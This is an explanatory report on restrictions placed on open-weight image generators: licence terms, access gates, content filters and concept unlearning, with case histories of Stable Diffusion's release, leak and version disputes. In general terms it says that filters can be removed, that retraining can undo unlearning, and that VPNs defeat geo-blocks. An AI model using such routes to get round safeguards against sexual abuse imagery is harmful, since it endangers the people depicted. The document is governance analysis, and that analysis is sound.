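# Licences, access gates and content filters on open-weight image models: what they say and what happens in practice

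## What is an open-weight image model, and how can its release be restricted?

An open-weight image model is an image generator whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machine. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. With the matching code, they turn a written description or another picture into a new picture. Developers who publish weights usually attach conditions, but the files are easy to copy, and once they are public it is unclear which conditions still bind anyone.

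Some open-weight image models are small enough to run on home computers. The generator in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) has 5.6 billion weights and takes up 11.2 gigabytes, and a compressed build runs on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Martindale (2026) reported in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, which has 7 billion weights, makes an image in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. Hardware used to be a restriction in itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and noted that home computers were unlikely to run large downloadable models. That barrier has mostly gone for image generators of this size.

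"Open" here means that the model's files are available, which is separate from what the licence permits. When Meta released the weights of its text model LLaMA in 2023, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected that the licence ruled out commercial reuse, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI*. Many developers also wouldn't call a model open source if its training data is private. People can still run an open-weight model on their own computers even if it fails both tests.

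### What is in the download

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, a guide from the company that runs the best-known site for sharing models, describes the parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the process. The main network predicts what noise to remove at each step, and a scheduler controls how the steps proceed. The denoising steps work on a compressed version of the image, which the variational autoencoder then expands into pixels.

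These parts are stored as ordinary files in folders. AEmotionStudio's *FLUX Klein 4B*, a copy of an earlier Black Forest Labs model, lists 7.4 gigabytes for the main network, 7.6 gigabytes for the text encoder and 160 megabytes for the autoencoder. The settings files total less than 15 megabytes. A free library such as Hugging Face's Diffusers usually joins the parts, and a few lines of code are enough to load the model and generate an image.

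Some downloads also contain a filter. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released with open weights in August 2022, came with a safety checker, a separate classifier that inspects images after the other parts have made them and withholds those it flags. The Hugging Face user ybelkada published a copy, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, in which the safety checker has its own folder beside the text encoder and the main network. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* also treats it as a separate component.

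### Downloading a model and asking a server

Alternatively, the company can keep the weights and sell or give away access to the model. The user types a request into a website, or a program sends it through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the company's machines return an image. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 this way in April 2022. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, screened finished images, asked users to register with a verified email address, suspended suspicious accounts and kept adjusting the system as problems came up.

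Researchers still got some sexual images past those controls. But Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Only OpenAI can read the service's logs, so outsiders can't rule it out. Stable Diffusion came out four months later with open weights, and its derivatives became standard tools for making NCII.

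When a model runs on a company's server, the company can monitor requests, limit their number, check who is sending them and block a user at any time, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Release*. When someone runs the weights at home, no request reaches the developer. Black Forest Labs offers FLUX 3 Image Klein both as a download and through its API, which starts at $0.009 an image, and the company receives only the prompts sent through the API.

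A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can refuse requests, though it may not do so. In late December 2025, users of xAI's closed model, Grok, used its image editor on photographs of real people and produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues. xAI could still change Grok's behaviour for every user by altering its own servers, but a developer cannot change copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, treats this as the starting point of the policy problem, and developers concede it. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs' account of its own safeguards, says that it is impossible to withdraw every copy if a flaw is discovered after release.

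Most of the evidence on misuse concerns NCII and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that here includes material generated by AI. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says people who make CSAM favour open models because the work happens offline, on the device, where there are few chances to moderate it. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on the forum 4chan where users request NCII, and identified 24,105 AI-generated items. They attributed over 42 percent of the images to the Stable Diffusion family, and about two thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model from Alibaba. These attributions are best guesses from a commercial detector. Because the board is devoted to sexual images, the data show which tools people use for abuse, but not what share of all image generation is abusive.

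### Four places to put a restriction

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the control that comes from running the model only on its own servers. The developer can still restrict use through a licence, an access gate, a content filter and choices made in training, each of which takes effect at a different stage. The FLUX.2 [klein] family from Black Forest Labs is a useful example because the company applied different conditions to two sizes of much the same model.

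The licence is a legal text that permits use of the files on certain terms. A term that forbids a purpose or a kind of conduct, such as commercial use or harassment, is a use restriction. It relies on people's willingness to comply or their fear of a lawsuit, because the software does not enforce it. Black Forest Labs put the 9-billion-parameter klein models under a non-commercial licence and the 4-billion-parameter ones under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, which is a standard open-source text that imposes few duties and forbids no uses.

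The model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a download) for the smaller model nonetheless lists forbidden uses. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* prohibits using the model to harass people, exploit minors or create NCII, but states directly below that nothing on the card restricts or modifies the licence. The list therefore has no force as a licence term, though much of what it covers is illegal in many countries anyway.

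An access gate is a step that a user must complete before downloading a model, such as ticking a box or filling in an application form. For example, Black Forest Labs requires developers and users to accept its conditions before they can get the 9-billion-parameter klein models from Hugging Face. A gate applies only once, to the person downloading the model. Solaiman called gates unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable systems, because the developer cannot tell whether an approved user has sent the weights to somebody else, but still saw some use in them because they make sharing somewhat harder.

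A content filter is code that checks the prompt before generation or the image afterwards. A company controls the filter on its own server, but someone running the model on a home computer can choose not to use it. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), a paper on testing image models for harmful specialisation, names the ease of removing such filters as the main challenge for open-weight models. Even on a server, a filter cannot see consent in a picture, so it has to block a broader or narrower category than the non-consensual images a licence can forbid. Solaiman noted that a technical filter may be unable to tell consensual sexual content from non-consensual. Black Forest Labs met the same difficulty when it had people label test images. Because they could not see consent, the labellers judged possible non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) partly by whether the person was undressed and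 still identifiable.

A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, or train the finished model further to suppress a concept, which is called concept unlearning. Every copy of the model includes these restrictions, because they are in the weights and not in a separate part that a user could delete. Black Forest Labs did both for FLUX.2 and hired a testing firm, Cinder, to attack the results with about 3,800 prompts aimed at NCII and CSAM. The later training cut successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions, and the released models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models. The company acknowledges that the test did not cover what happens when someone retrains the model to undo the suppression.

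Stability AI removed adult images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, and Kamachee and colleagues compared what people had since shared with each version on Civitai, a popular site for image models. Searches for sexual terms returned at least 179,345 images for the 1.x versions and 128 for the 2.x versions. This gap overstates the filtering's effect on sexual use, because people used the 2.x versions much less for every purpose. A fairer measure is the number of sexual models users had built for each non-sexual one, which still fell substantially, from 0.49 for 1.x to 0.20 for 2.x. The filtering may itself have caused part of the wider drop in use, as some users complained that they had abandoned version 2.0 because of it.

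Researchers disagree about how long such measures hold against deliberate retraining. Casper put the limit of current techniques at a few dozen steps of adversarial training, or a couple of hundred at best, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Kamachee and colleagues cite an unlearning method for diffusion models that withstood up to 2,500 steps, a number that a patient hobbyist with a good graphics card could still reach.

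### From developer to user

Several parties may stand between the developer and the person who makes an image. The developer trains the model and chooses the terms. A host stores the model or runs it for others. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) studies three hosts, Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub. Hosts can restrict a model in several ways. When a YouTuber uploaded a text model trained on 4chan posts in 2022, Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed keeping it online with more warnings and without its one-click demonstration. The staff later blocked access altogether.

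The makers of derivatives come next in the chain. Derivatives are models made from another model by further training, merging or compression. The most common kind of addition is a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that lets a model generate a new subject or style without changing the original weights. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024. Cui and colleagues note that as few as 20 photographs are enough to teach a model a particular person's appearance. Makers of derivatives often upload their work back to a host, where others modify it further.

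The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, has pointed out that an app operator can build a closed consumer product on top of an open base model. Like any server owner, the operator can then see requests, filter them and close accounts. The original developer no longer has these powers and may never have heard of the operator.

The last party is the user, who may use the model only through an app or may download the files directly from a host. That host may carry a mirror, which is a copy of a model's files published somewhere other than the developer's own page. AEmotionStudio, for example, mirrors klein with the same weights. It gives "supply-chain resilience" as the reason, so that its software keeps working if the original disappears. Apache 2.0 permits this. The mirror would also make it harder for the developer to withdraw the model.

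### Stated, accepted, obeyed, enforced

A restriction can be stated, accepted, obeyed and enforced, and claims about whether restrictions "work" tend to conflate these four things. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence requires anyone who uses the 9-billion-parameter klein models to run filters or review the images by hand. Users accept this duty by consenting on Hugging Face. Neither Black Forest Labs nor Hugging Face can observe whether a user then obeys it, for example by keeping a filter running at home. Enforcement requires somebody to discover the breach, identify the person and have some means of acting, such as a lawsuit, a takedown or a closed account.

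Evidence for one of these four is not evidence for the next. A million clicks on a consent button would be evidence of a million acceptances, but not evidence about filters. Someone who downloads a model from a mirror may also obey the terms without ever seeing them, by leaving the default settings alone. The criminal law on CSAM applies even to people who have accepted no terms.

Developers and their critics disagree about whether licences can be enforced. Black Forest Labs describes its licences as "enforceable", while Kamachee and colleagues, writing about Stable Diffusion, call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. Both descriptions may be right, because a court could uphold a licence against a business that sells access to the model under its own name even if breaches on private computers go unnoticed.

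## What do the licences forbid, and whom do they claim to bind?

Stable Diffusion's original licence dates from 2022, but people still download models it covers. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Among models uploaded in the last year of that period, a new copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, with 2.4 percent of downloads.

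The licence is *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), from CompVis, the Munich research group behind the original model. RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence". An OpenRAIL licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model free of charge, but lists forbidden uses.

### The permission and the people it covers

The licence begins by giving users free, worldwide and irrevocable copyright permission to copy, change, display, sublicense and distribute the model, its derivatives and the code published with it. It gives similar permission for the contributors' patents but does not cover the training data. It allows commercial use, so a company may sell images, sell a modified model or charge for access to one.

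A user who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses the patent permission. No equivalent clause ends the copyright permission when someone breaks the rules on use, although that permission is granted "subject to the terms and conditions" of the licence. Lawyers could argue about whether that phrase makes someone who breaks those rules a copyright infringer.

The licence binds "You", which it defines as anyone who exercises its permissions or uses the model for any purpose, including through a finished application. This definition covers someone who types prompts into an app built on Stable Diffusion, even if they have never seen the licence.

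### The eleven forbidden uses

The forbidden uses are in an appendix called Attachment A. The user agrees not to use the model or its derivatives to:

- break any applicable law or regulation;
- exploit or harm minors, or try to;
- generate or spread verifiably false content in order to harm others;
- generate or spread personal information that can be used to harm someone;
- defame, disparage or otherwise harass others;
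- make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create binding obligations;
- discriminate against or harm people because of their social behaviour or personality;
- exploit a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, to distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way;
- discriminate against people on the basis of legally protected characteristics;
- give medical advice or interpret medical results;
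- produce information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum, such as predictions that someone will commit a crime.

The list does not include nudity, pornography, deepfakes, imitating a living artist, or passing off a generated picture as a photograph. Most of these could still breach one of the general clauses in some circumstances, but someone would have to argue that they did.

The clauses also use different tests. The ban on false content applies only if the user means to harm someone, which is hard to establish from a picture alone. Both discrimination clauses cover the effect of a use as well as its intention, so a user could breach them by accident. The medical clause rules out a tool for reading scans regardless of the user's intention or how well the tool works.

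Several clauses, such as the one on asylum claims, seem out of place in a licence for an image generator. They come from a licence for a language model. BigScience, an international research project, wrote the BLOOM RAIL licence for its language model BLOOM, then adapted it into the BigScience OpenRAIL-M licence, which any developer can attach to any model. In its FAQ, the RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes these licences, describes the Stable Diffusion licence as an updated version of BigScience OpenRAIL-M. The group's post announcing OpenRAIL-M, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, instead traces the Stable Diffusion licence to BLOOM RAIL. The discrepancy matters little because the two BigScience licences are almost the same.

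The Stable Diffusion version has a new preamble and leaves out two of BigScience's forbidden uses. Item (e) prohibited publishing generated content without a clear notice that a machine had made it, and item (g) prohibited impersonating people without their consent, such as through deepfakes. Both would have affected a good deal of ordinary art. An illustrator who posted a generated picture without a label would have broken (e), and a satirist who put a minister's face on a clown might have broken (g). But (g) was also the clause that came closest to naming NCII.

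Other licences kept a consent rule. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from responsible AI licences into 22 kinds. Five of the licences it compares forbid users to synthesise or alter a real person's appearance or voice without informed consent. Such a clause covers a fake nude much more clearly than the general ban on harassment does, because it applies whatever the maker intended.

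### Passing the restrictions on

Paragraph 4 of the licence contains a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the same use restrictions in whatever agreement governs it, and to notify later users of them. The distributor must also provide a copy of the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark any files it has changed. Under paragraph 5, everyone must require their own users to comply.

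Under CompVis's licence, distribution includes offering the model through a website or an API, so the operator of an app has to bind its customers to the use restrictions even if it never gives them a file. Derivatives include retrained and modified models, and also new models trained on images from Stable Diffusion to perform similarly. Only the accompanying code can be passed on without the use restrictions.

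The RAIL Initiative compares this arrangement to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that modified software must carry the same terms as the original. Under OpenRAIL, however, only the use restrictions have to carry over. In the group's own example, a company that fine-tunes a model to run a commercial chatbot may sell the result under its own commercial licence, provided that licence repeats the restrictions. The arrangement relies on every later distributor repeating them too. If one leaves them out, the next recipient may have no notice of any restriction.

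### Images, updates and remote control

The licensor claims no rights in the images that users make, but paragraph 6 makes users accountable for each image and its later uses, none of which may contravene the licence. Someone who generates a harmless portrait and later posts it to harass the person in it would breach the licence by posting it. People who receive only the image appear to fall outside the licence's definition of "You", because they haven't used the model or exercised any permission under the licence.

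Paragraph 7 reserves what looks like the licensor's strongest power, the right to restrict usage that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. The RAIL Initiative cites the same paragraph of the BigScience licence as one way for a licensor to respond to misuse. But the developer cannot exercise this right over weights on a home computer, because it has no access to that copy.

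The same paragraph requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience intended this for emergencies, such as a serious fault in a version, but some in the AI community objected that users might have to adopt every new release even if it was worse. On a strict reading, the clause would have pushed people from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to version 2.0, which some disliked because of its filtered training data. A later variant, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the requirement.

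### Licences that restrict trade, size or place

Many other image-model licences restrict who may use the model or whether they may profit from it, and the most familiar kind is the non-commercial licence. Black Forest Labs uses one for its larger klein models, and NVIDIA uses similar terms for its first autoregressive image generator, Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, released on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* that the model card limits use to non-commercial research and evaluation. Anyone can download the 133 gigabytes of weights without requesting access, but NVIDIA's reference setup needs four H100 data-centre processors, so at present the hardware requirement probably excludes more people than the licence does.

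"Research and evaluation" is narrower than "non-commercial". A parent who makes a birthday card earns nothing from it, but isn't doing research either.

NVIDIA's terms vary from one licence to another. The model card for its *NL Diffusion Image* (2026), another image generator, describes the model as "for research and development only" and puts it under the NVIDIA Open Source License Agreement. Under the company's Open Model Agreement, published in April (NVIDIA, 2026), users may exploit a model commercially and distribute derivatives, and NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs. That agreement also states that anyone who uses, copies or modifies any portion of the work thereby agrees to be bound. Like the Stable Diffusion licence, it claims to bind these people even if they have not clicked to accept it.

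Some developers set different terms for large companies. Stability AI's Community License, introduced in July 2024, is free for individuals and companies with annual revenue under $1 million, and bigger companies have to buy a licence. McDuff and colleagues note that Meta's licence for Llama 2, a text model, imposes additional requirements on products with more than 700 million monthly users. These thresholds restrict competitors and large customers, and have little to do with preventing harm.

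Tencent has restricted use by territory. Its September 2025 licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, so users there have no permission under it, even for harmless purposes.

### Licences with no forbidden uses

Like the smaller klein models, a recent image generator from Ant Group has a permissive licence. Faisal reports that the company released it under MIT in the same week as NVIDIA's research-only release.

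Developers sometimes publish a list of forbidden uses next to a permissive licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that such lists have little legal basis. They read Apache 2.0 as granting broad rights unconditionally, without requiring users to accept anything, and as setting out every condition for redistribution, so that a separate policy can't take any of those rights back.

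Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which are not image generators. In the sample that Chae and colleagues examined, neither the licences nor the model cards mentioned this policy, so a user could read both without learning that it exists. Google does a little better with its Gemma models, whose cards refer to a separate list of prohibited uses.

### One request under three licences

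Suppose a small studio sells generated pictures. Most customers want book covers, but one sends photographs of a former girlfriend and asks for a realistic nude of her. The studio runs the model on its own computer and delivers only the finished file.

If the studio uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, the licence allows it to sell book covers. It is harder to tell whether the licence allows the nude, because no clause mentions nude images. If the customer plans to humiliate the woman and the studio knows it, the bans on harassment and on harmful false content both apply. If he says he wants the picture for himself, it is uncertain whether those bans apply. The answer may then depend on the ban on illegal uses, and so on whether the law where the studio is located allows making such images.

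The licence binds the studio, which ran the model, but probably not the customer, who received only a picture. If the studio had instead put the model on a website and let him type the prompt himself, he would be a user of the model, and the studio would be a distributor with a duty to impose the restrictions on him.

The licence for NVIDIA's November model allows only non-commercial research, which rules out client work, so the studio may not make the nude or the book covers. The woman's consent would not change this. The licence forbids the abusive picture only as part of a general ban on business and private use, so you can't tell from a breach whether anyone was harmed.

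The smaller klein model's Apache 2.0 licence forbids neither job, and the model card's ban on NCII does not change the licence. The only legal limits on the studio are those that apply to everybody.

The woman in the photographs is not a party to any of these licences. Under an OpenRAIL licence she could report the misuse to the licensor, but the RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion. If CompVis did nothing, the licence would give her no obvious way to act herself.

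### How common each kind of licence is

Three studies have counted licences on Hugging Face. All cover models of every kind, including text generators and classifiers, so none gives the share for image generators alone.

| Study | What it counted | No forbidden uses | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | 174,163 models with a licence, January 2024 | 55.6% (Apache and MIT) | 24.0% (RAIL licences) |
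| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | 61.4% (permissive licences) | 17.8% (custom licences with use policies) |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of leading models, January to August 2025 | 55.1% ("open use" licences) | 9.7% (licences with acceptable use policies) |

The earliest study, by McDuff and colleagues, found 209 models under RAIL licences in September 2022, about 1 percent of the total, and 41,700 in January 2024. They attribute the rise to a few prominent projects and the many derivatives people built on them. Use restrictions were most common among text-to-image models, because of Stable Diffusion. Its flow-down clause requires anyone who publishes a derivative to keep the restrictions, and many of the 41,700 models were probably small additions to Stable Diffusion. The growth therefore doesn't show that each model's developer chose a RAIL licence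 over the alternatives.

The studies measured different things, so the later figures don't necessarily show a retreat from use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues counted a style add-on that hardly anyone downloaded the same as a model with millions of users. When they ranked licences by downloads instead, RAIL fell from second place to fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. Even at the height of RAIL's growth, the most popular models mostly used other licences.

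There also seems to have been a real shift away from licences with acceptable use policies after 2023. Longpre and colleagues put these licences at 14.5 percent of downloads in 2023 and 9.7 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, Chinese developers released popular models on permissive terms. Qwen models alone, mostly under Apache 2.0, made up 19.2 percent of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined.

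Longpre and colleagues' table doesn't support their statement that licences with use conditions increased and open-use licences are in steep decline. The share of open-use licences was 54.1 percent in 2023 and 55.1 percent in 2025. Open-use licences and licences with acceptable use policies both had somewhat lower shares in 2025 than in the earlier years taken together. The changes are clearer for models with no documented licence, which rose from 17.3 percent of downloads in the period to 2022 to 31.2 percent in 2025, and for licences that require attribution, which grew from almost nothing to 3 percent.

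In the same study, models that required users to accept conditions made up 2.4 percent of downloads in 2025, and those that also asked for personal information made up another 1.2 percent. Both figures were zero before 2023, but the great majority of downloads in 2025 still involved no access gate.

### The case for use restrictions

The people who wrote these licences present them as a middle way between publishing a model without restrictions and not publishing it. McDuff and colleagues, several of whom belong to the RAIL Initiative, argue that a research team without lawyers used to have only those two choices, and that a ready-made licence lets it share its work while refusing certain uses. They interviewed four AI researchers and developers who had adopted such licences, and all four described this tension. The sample is small and includes nobody who considered the licences and turned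 them down.

Their second argument is that licences can be written faster and in more detail than laws. Legislators take years to respond to a new technology and have to write general rules, while a developer knows the weaknesses of a particular model and can write a clause about them. For example, a translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for holiday menus but dangerous for medical records, and its developer can use the licence to allow the first use and forbid the second from the day of release.

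Another argument for the licences is that their terms will deter misuse without any lawsuit, since companies employ legal teams to keep them compliant with the agreements they adopt. This is plausible for a company with a reputation and assets to protect, but much less so for an anonymous person making non-consensual intimate images at home. The RAIL Initiative acknowledges that restrictions alone may not prevent misuse. McDuff and colleagues offer evidence that developers adopted the licences, but none that users behaved differently as a result.

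### The open-source objection

The oldest objection is that a licence with forbidden uses is not open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires an open-source licence to permit use in any field of endeavour. The RAIL Initiative agrees that its licences don't meet this requirement, but still calls them "open" because they allow people to reuse, adapt and sell the model for any purpose they don't forbid.

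The disagreement has practical consequences. Nobody can release a derivative of an OpenRAIL model under a standard open-source licence, because the derivative has to keep the restrictions. The GPL, a widely used copyleft licence, does not let developers add restrictions, so McDuff and colleagues warn that a project with GPL components may be unable to adopt OpenRAIL. Someone who combines parts under several responsible AI licences will probably have to follow the strictest set of terms.

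Vague wording makes these restrictions more burdensome. A cartoonist who mocks a public figure is arguably using the model to "disparage" someone, which Attachment A forbids with no exception for satire. A hospital that adapts Stable Diffusion to help interpret scans breaches the medical clause even if doctors check every result. The RAIL Initiative advises such users to ask the licensor for separate permission. Open-source licences exist largely to make such requests unnecessary, and the cartoonist would be asking a private group for permission to do something that is legal in many countries.

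Chae and colleagues accept that open-source licences and use restrictions are incompatible. They would replace Apache and MIT for open-weight models with purpose-written licences that incorporate a standard use policy. They also recognise the weaknesses of existing policies, which differ between developers and which private companies write on their own. A standard policy would reduce the differences but leave open who should decide what it forbids.

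## Do access gates keep anyone out?

The Stable Diffusion licence is meant to apply even to people who have never read it. An access gate lets a developer show people the terms before they download anything, and turn some of them away. Hugging Face provides a standard gate that any author can switch on, and the developers of Stable Diffusion used it in 2022.

### How a gate works on Hugging Face

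Models on Hugging Face have no gate by default. If an author adds one, a visitor must log in, open the model's page in a browser and agree to share a username and email address with the author, according to the site's guide, *Gated models*. Under the default setting, the site approves every request automatically, so the visitor can download the files straight away. The author can instead choose manual approval and decide on each request.

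Authors can add their own questions. The guide's sample form has boxes for a company name and a country, a menu of purposes (research, education or other) and a tick box for agreeing to non-commercial use only. Authors can also run checks outside Hugging Face and use a script to approve the people who pass. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, people had to apply on Meta's own website. Authors can charge for access in the same way.

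Hugging Face approves individuals, never whole organisations. However, according to its *Gating Group Collections*, a company with an enterprise account can group several models into a collection that requires only one access request. Anyone approved for one model can also download the others, including any the company adds later. A user approved for a weaker model might therefore later get a powerful one without making a new request.

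Another setting blocks visitors from the European Union. A developer whose licence excludes the EU, as Tencent's does for HunyuanImage 3.0, could use it to apply the same exclusion to the download page. The site works out a visitor's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, so someone in Paris could get round the block with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country.

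Authors can withdraw anyone's access at any time, without notice, even if the site approved the request automatically. The person can then no longer download the files from that page but keeps any they have already downloaded, so withdrawal is useful mainly against people who want updates.

### What a click records

The developer of a gated model can download a report on everyone who has requested access. It lists each person's username, the name on their profile, their email address, the status of their request, and the times of the request and the decision. Developers can also see the answers to any extra questions. These records are good evidence that someone using a particular account agreed to the terms at a particular time, which might help a developer who later needs to prove acceptance in court.

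A completed access form is poor evidence of who the person is or what they plan to do. Under automatic approval, nobody reads the form before the site releases the files. A user can invent a company, choose "Research" from the menu, tick the non-commercial box and still download the model. Its author may notice the lie in the access report a week later and block the account, but the user will already have a copy.

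If a model turns out to have a serious fault, its author can also use the list of users to email everyone who downloaded it from the gated page.

A gate also puts some people off, though they may not be the people the developer was worried about. In *Gated model in Transformers Quickstart docs*, a user describes getting an error in a beginner's tutorial because the example model, Llama 2, was gated. They switched to an ungated model and carried on, complaining only that the tutorial should have warned readers that they would have to give Meta personal data. The gate kept this person away from Llama 2 but didn't limit what they could do, because another model served their purpose just as well.

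### The Stable Diffusion release of August 2022

Stable Diffusion is the best-known test of an access gate on an image model. Its developers planned to release the weights to researchers before the public. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* told researchers that Hugging Face would host the weights "once you get access". Meanwhile, more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day.

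At this stage, CompVis offered the weights "only for academic research purposes upon request", according to the README that accompanied the code (*README from CompViz/stable-diffusion*). It called the arrangement an "experiment in safe and community-driven publication" and promised a public release under a more permissive licence. Applicants had to give an email address and a reason for wanting the model, according to *The Slippery Slope from DALLE-2 to Deepfake Anarchy* (Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, 2022), a critical account of the release.

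The researchers' licence was only a few lines long and much stricter than the OpenRAIL licence that replaced it. It reserved all rights, limited the weights to research, and forbade recipients to distribute them "directly or indirectly" without the authors' consent. Patrick Esser, one of the model's developers, made the switch, and the record of his change, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022), shows both texts.

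Somebody put the model's weights online before the public release, despite the access gate. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, describes a reported leak on 4chan, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. No account of the leak identifies the person responsible, but if it was an approved researcher, they broke the licence's main rule within weeks of accepting it.

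The date of the leak is uncertain. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 17 August, which could be the day of the leak or the day people began misusing the model. Casper and colleagues say only that the leak came "a few days" before 22 August, which fits the 17th and the 19th equally well. Solaiman puts it 12 days after Stability AI first let people use the model on its servers, but doesn't date that event. Stability AI's announcement of the public release doesn't mention a leak.

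The developers' own pages show that the release of the weights on 22 August was open to everyone, although Casper and colleagues write that Stability AI planned to provide them that day to people it had approved. Esser's change deleted the sentence about academic requests and added a licence dated 22 August. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* linked to the weights without mentioning an application, and recommended version 1.4 over version 1.3, which it had given to researchers. The form on the download page described the model as "open access and available to all". The approval process that Casper and colleagues describe belonged to the research stage.

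Stability AI was about to release the weights to everyone, so the leak brought public access forward by days. It shows that a gate can fail quickly when many people want the files, but we can't use it to estimate how much harm a lasting gate might have prevented, because the developers never intended this one to last.

### "Just one click away"

After 22 August, users still had to complete a form, but anyone could do so. The form originally stated that the model had a licence users should know about before using it, and added, "don't worry you are just one click away!" Below that were a three-point summary of the licence and then a tick box labelled "I have read the License and agree with its terms".

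A Hugging Face staff member with the username meg proposed a more sober version in *Updating gated license details to be a bit more serious*. It dropped the reassurance, described the licence as "further specifying rights and usage", and moved the notice about sharing contact details to the end. On rights in the images, it changed "We claim no rights" to "CompVis claims no rights". The same staff member submitted a matching request for version 1.4 on 23 August 2022, and a colleague merged it the next day.

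The tick box and the three-point summary otherwise stayed the same, so people who accepted on the first day agreed to the same terms as those who accepted later. Neither version of the summary described those terms well. Its first point prohibited deliberately producing or sharing "illegal or harmful" content, but the summary omitted the bans on medical advice and on uses in policing or asylum cases. A hospital researcher who read only the summary would not have known that the licence might forbid their project.

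Its third point allowed users to redistribute the weights if they kept the use restrictions and included a copy of the licence. The researchers' licence had forbidden this. The new one did not require redistributors to add a gate, so someone who clicked through on 23 August could have published an ungated copy the same day without breaking any rule. Some makers of derivatives added one anyway. A group called AIML reused almost the same form for a model it published on Hugging Face, adding its own name to CompVis's in the sentence about rights in the images.

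At least one person mistook the form for an application. In October 2022, a user called rat111 posted *Access Request* on the page for version 1.4, asking, "May I get access for personal use." Others may have made the same mistake and left without posting, but there is no way to count them.

### The dispute over version 1.5

The next version caused a public argument over who had the right to release it. Stable Diffusion was a joint project. Esser worked at Runway, a company that makes creative AI tools, his co-developer Robin Rombach was at the university in Munich, and Stability AI paid for the computing. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property.

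Hugging Face left the model up. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, staff member julien-c wrote that Hugging Face did not know what the two companies had agreed. He said it had flagged the model as possibly disputed while it waited for a formal legal request, and he asked both companies to explain themselves in the thread.

Runway's chief executive denied any breach, pointed out that the model was already under the OpenRAIL licence and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew its takedown request, and Hugging Face closed the thread. After that, one commenter said they were copying the whole repository, and another shared a demo they had adapted to the new version. A later takedown would not have removed copies on people's own computers.

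Runway later removed its repository from Hugging Face, but mirrors remained. One is under an account named after the model, stable-diffusion-v1-5, and the Hugging Face page for a converted version lists that copy as its source. Another is the copy by ybelkada. Version 1.5 remained widely used, with one copy ranking second in Longpre and colleagues' count of downloads of recent uploads. The licence allowed all of this. Runway's removal would have broken any program that fetched the model from the old address, but the programmer could fix it by changing the address.

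The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal by hosts as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated people, because it makes copies harder to find. But the barrier was very low for version 1.5, because a search for the model's name on the same site would have turned up a copy.

### Leaks from companies that kept their weights private

A developer that never offers a download can also lose control of its weights. NovelAI, a subscription service, trained an anime-style image generator based on Stable Diffusion and opened it to customers on 3 October 2022. Three days later, hackers broke into its server and released the model and the training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023). Anyone could then download the files and make pictures at home for free in a few seconds.

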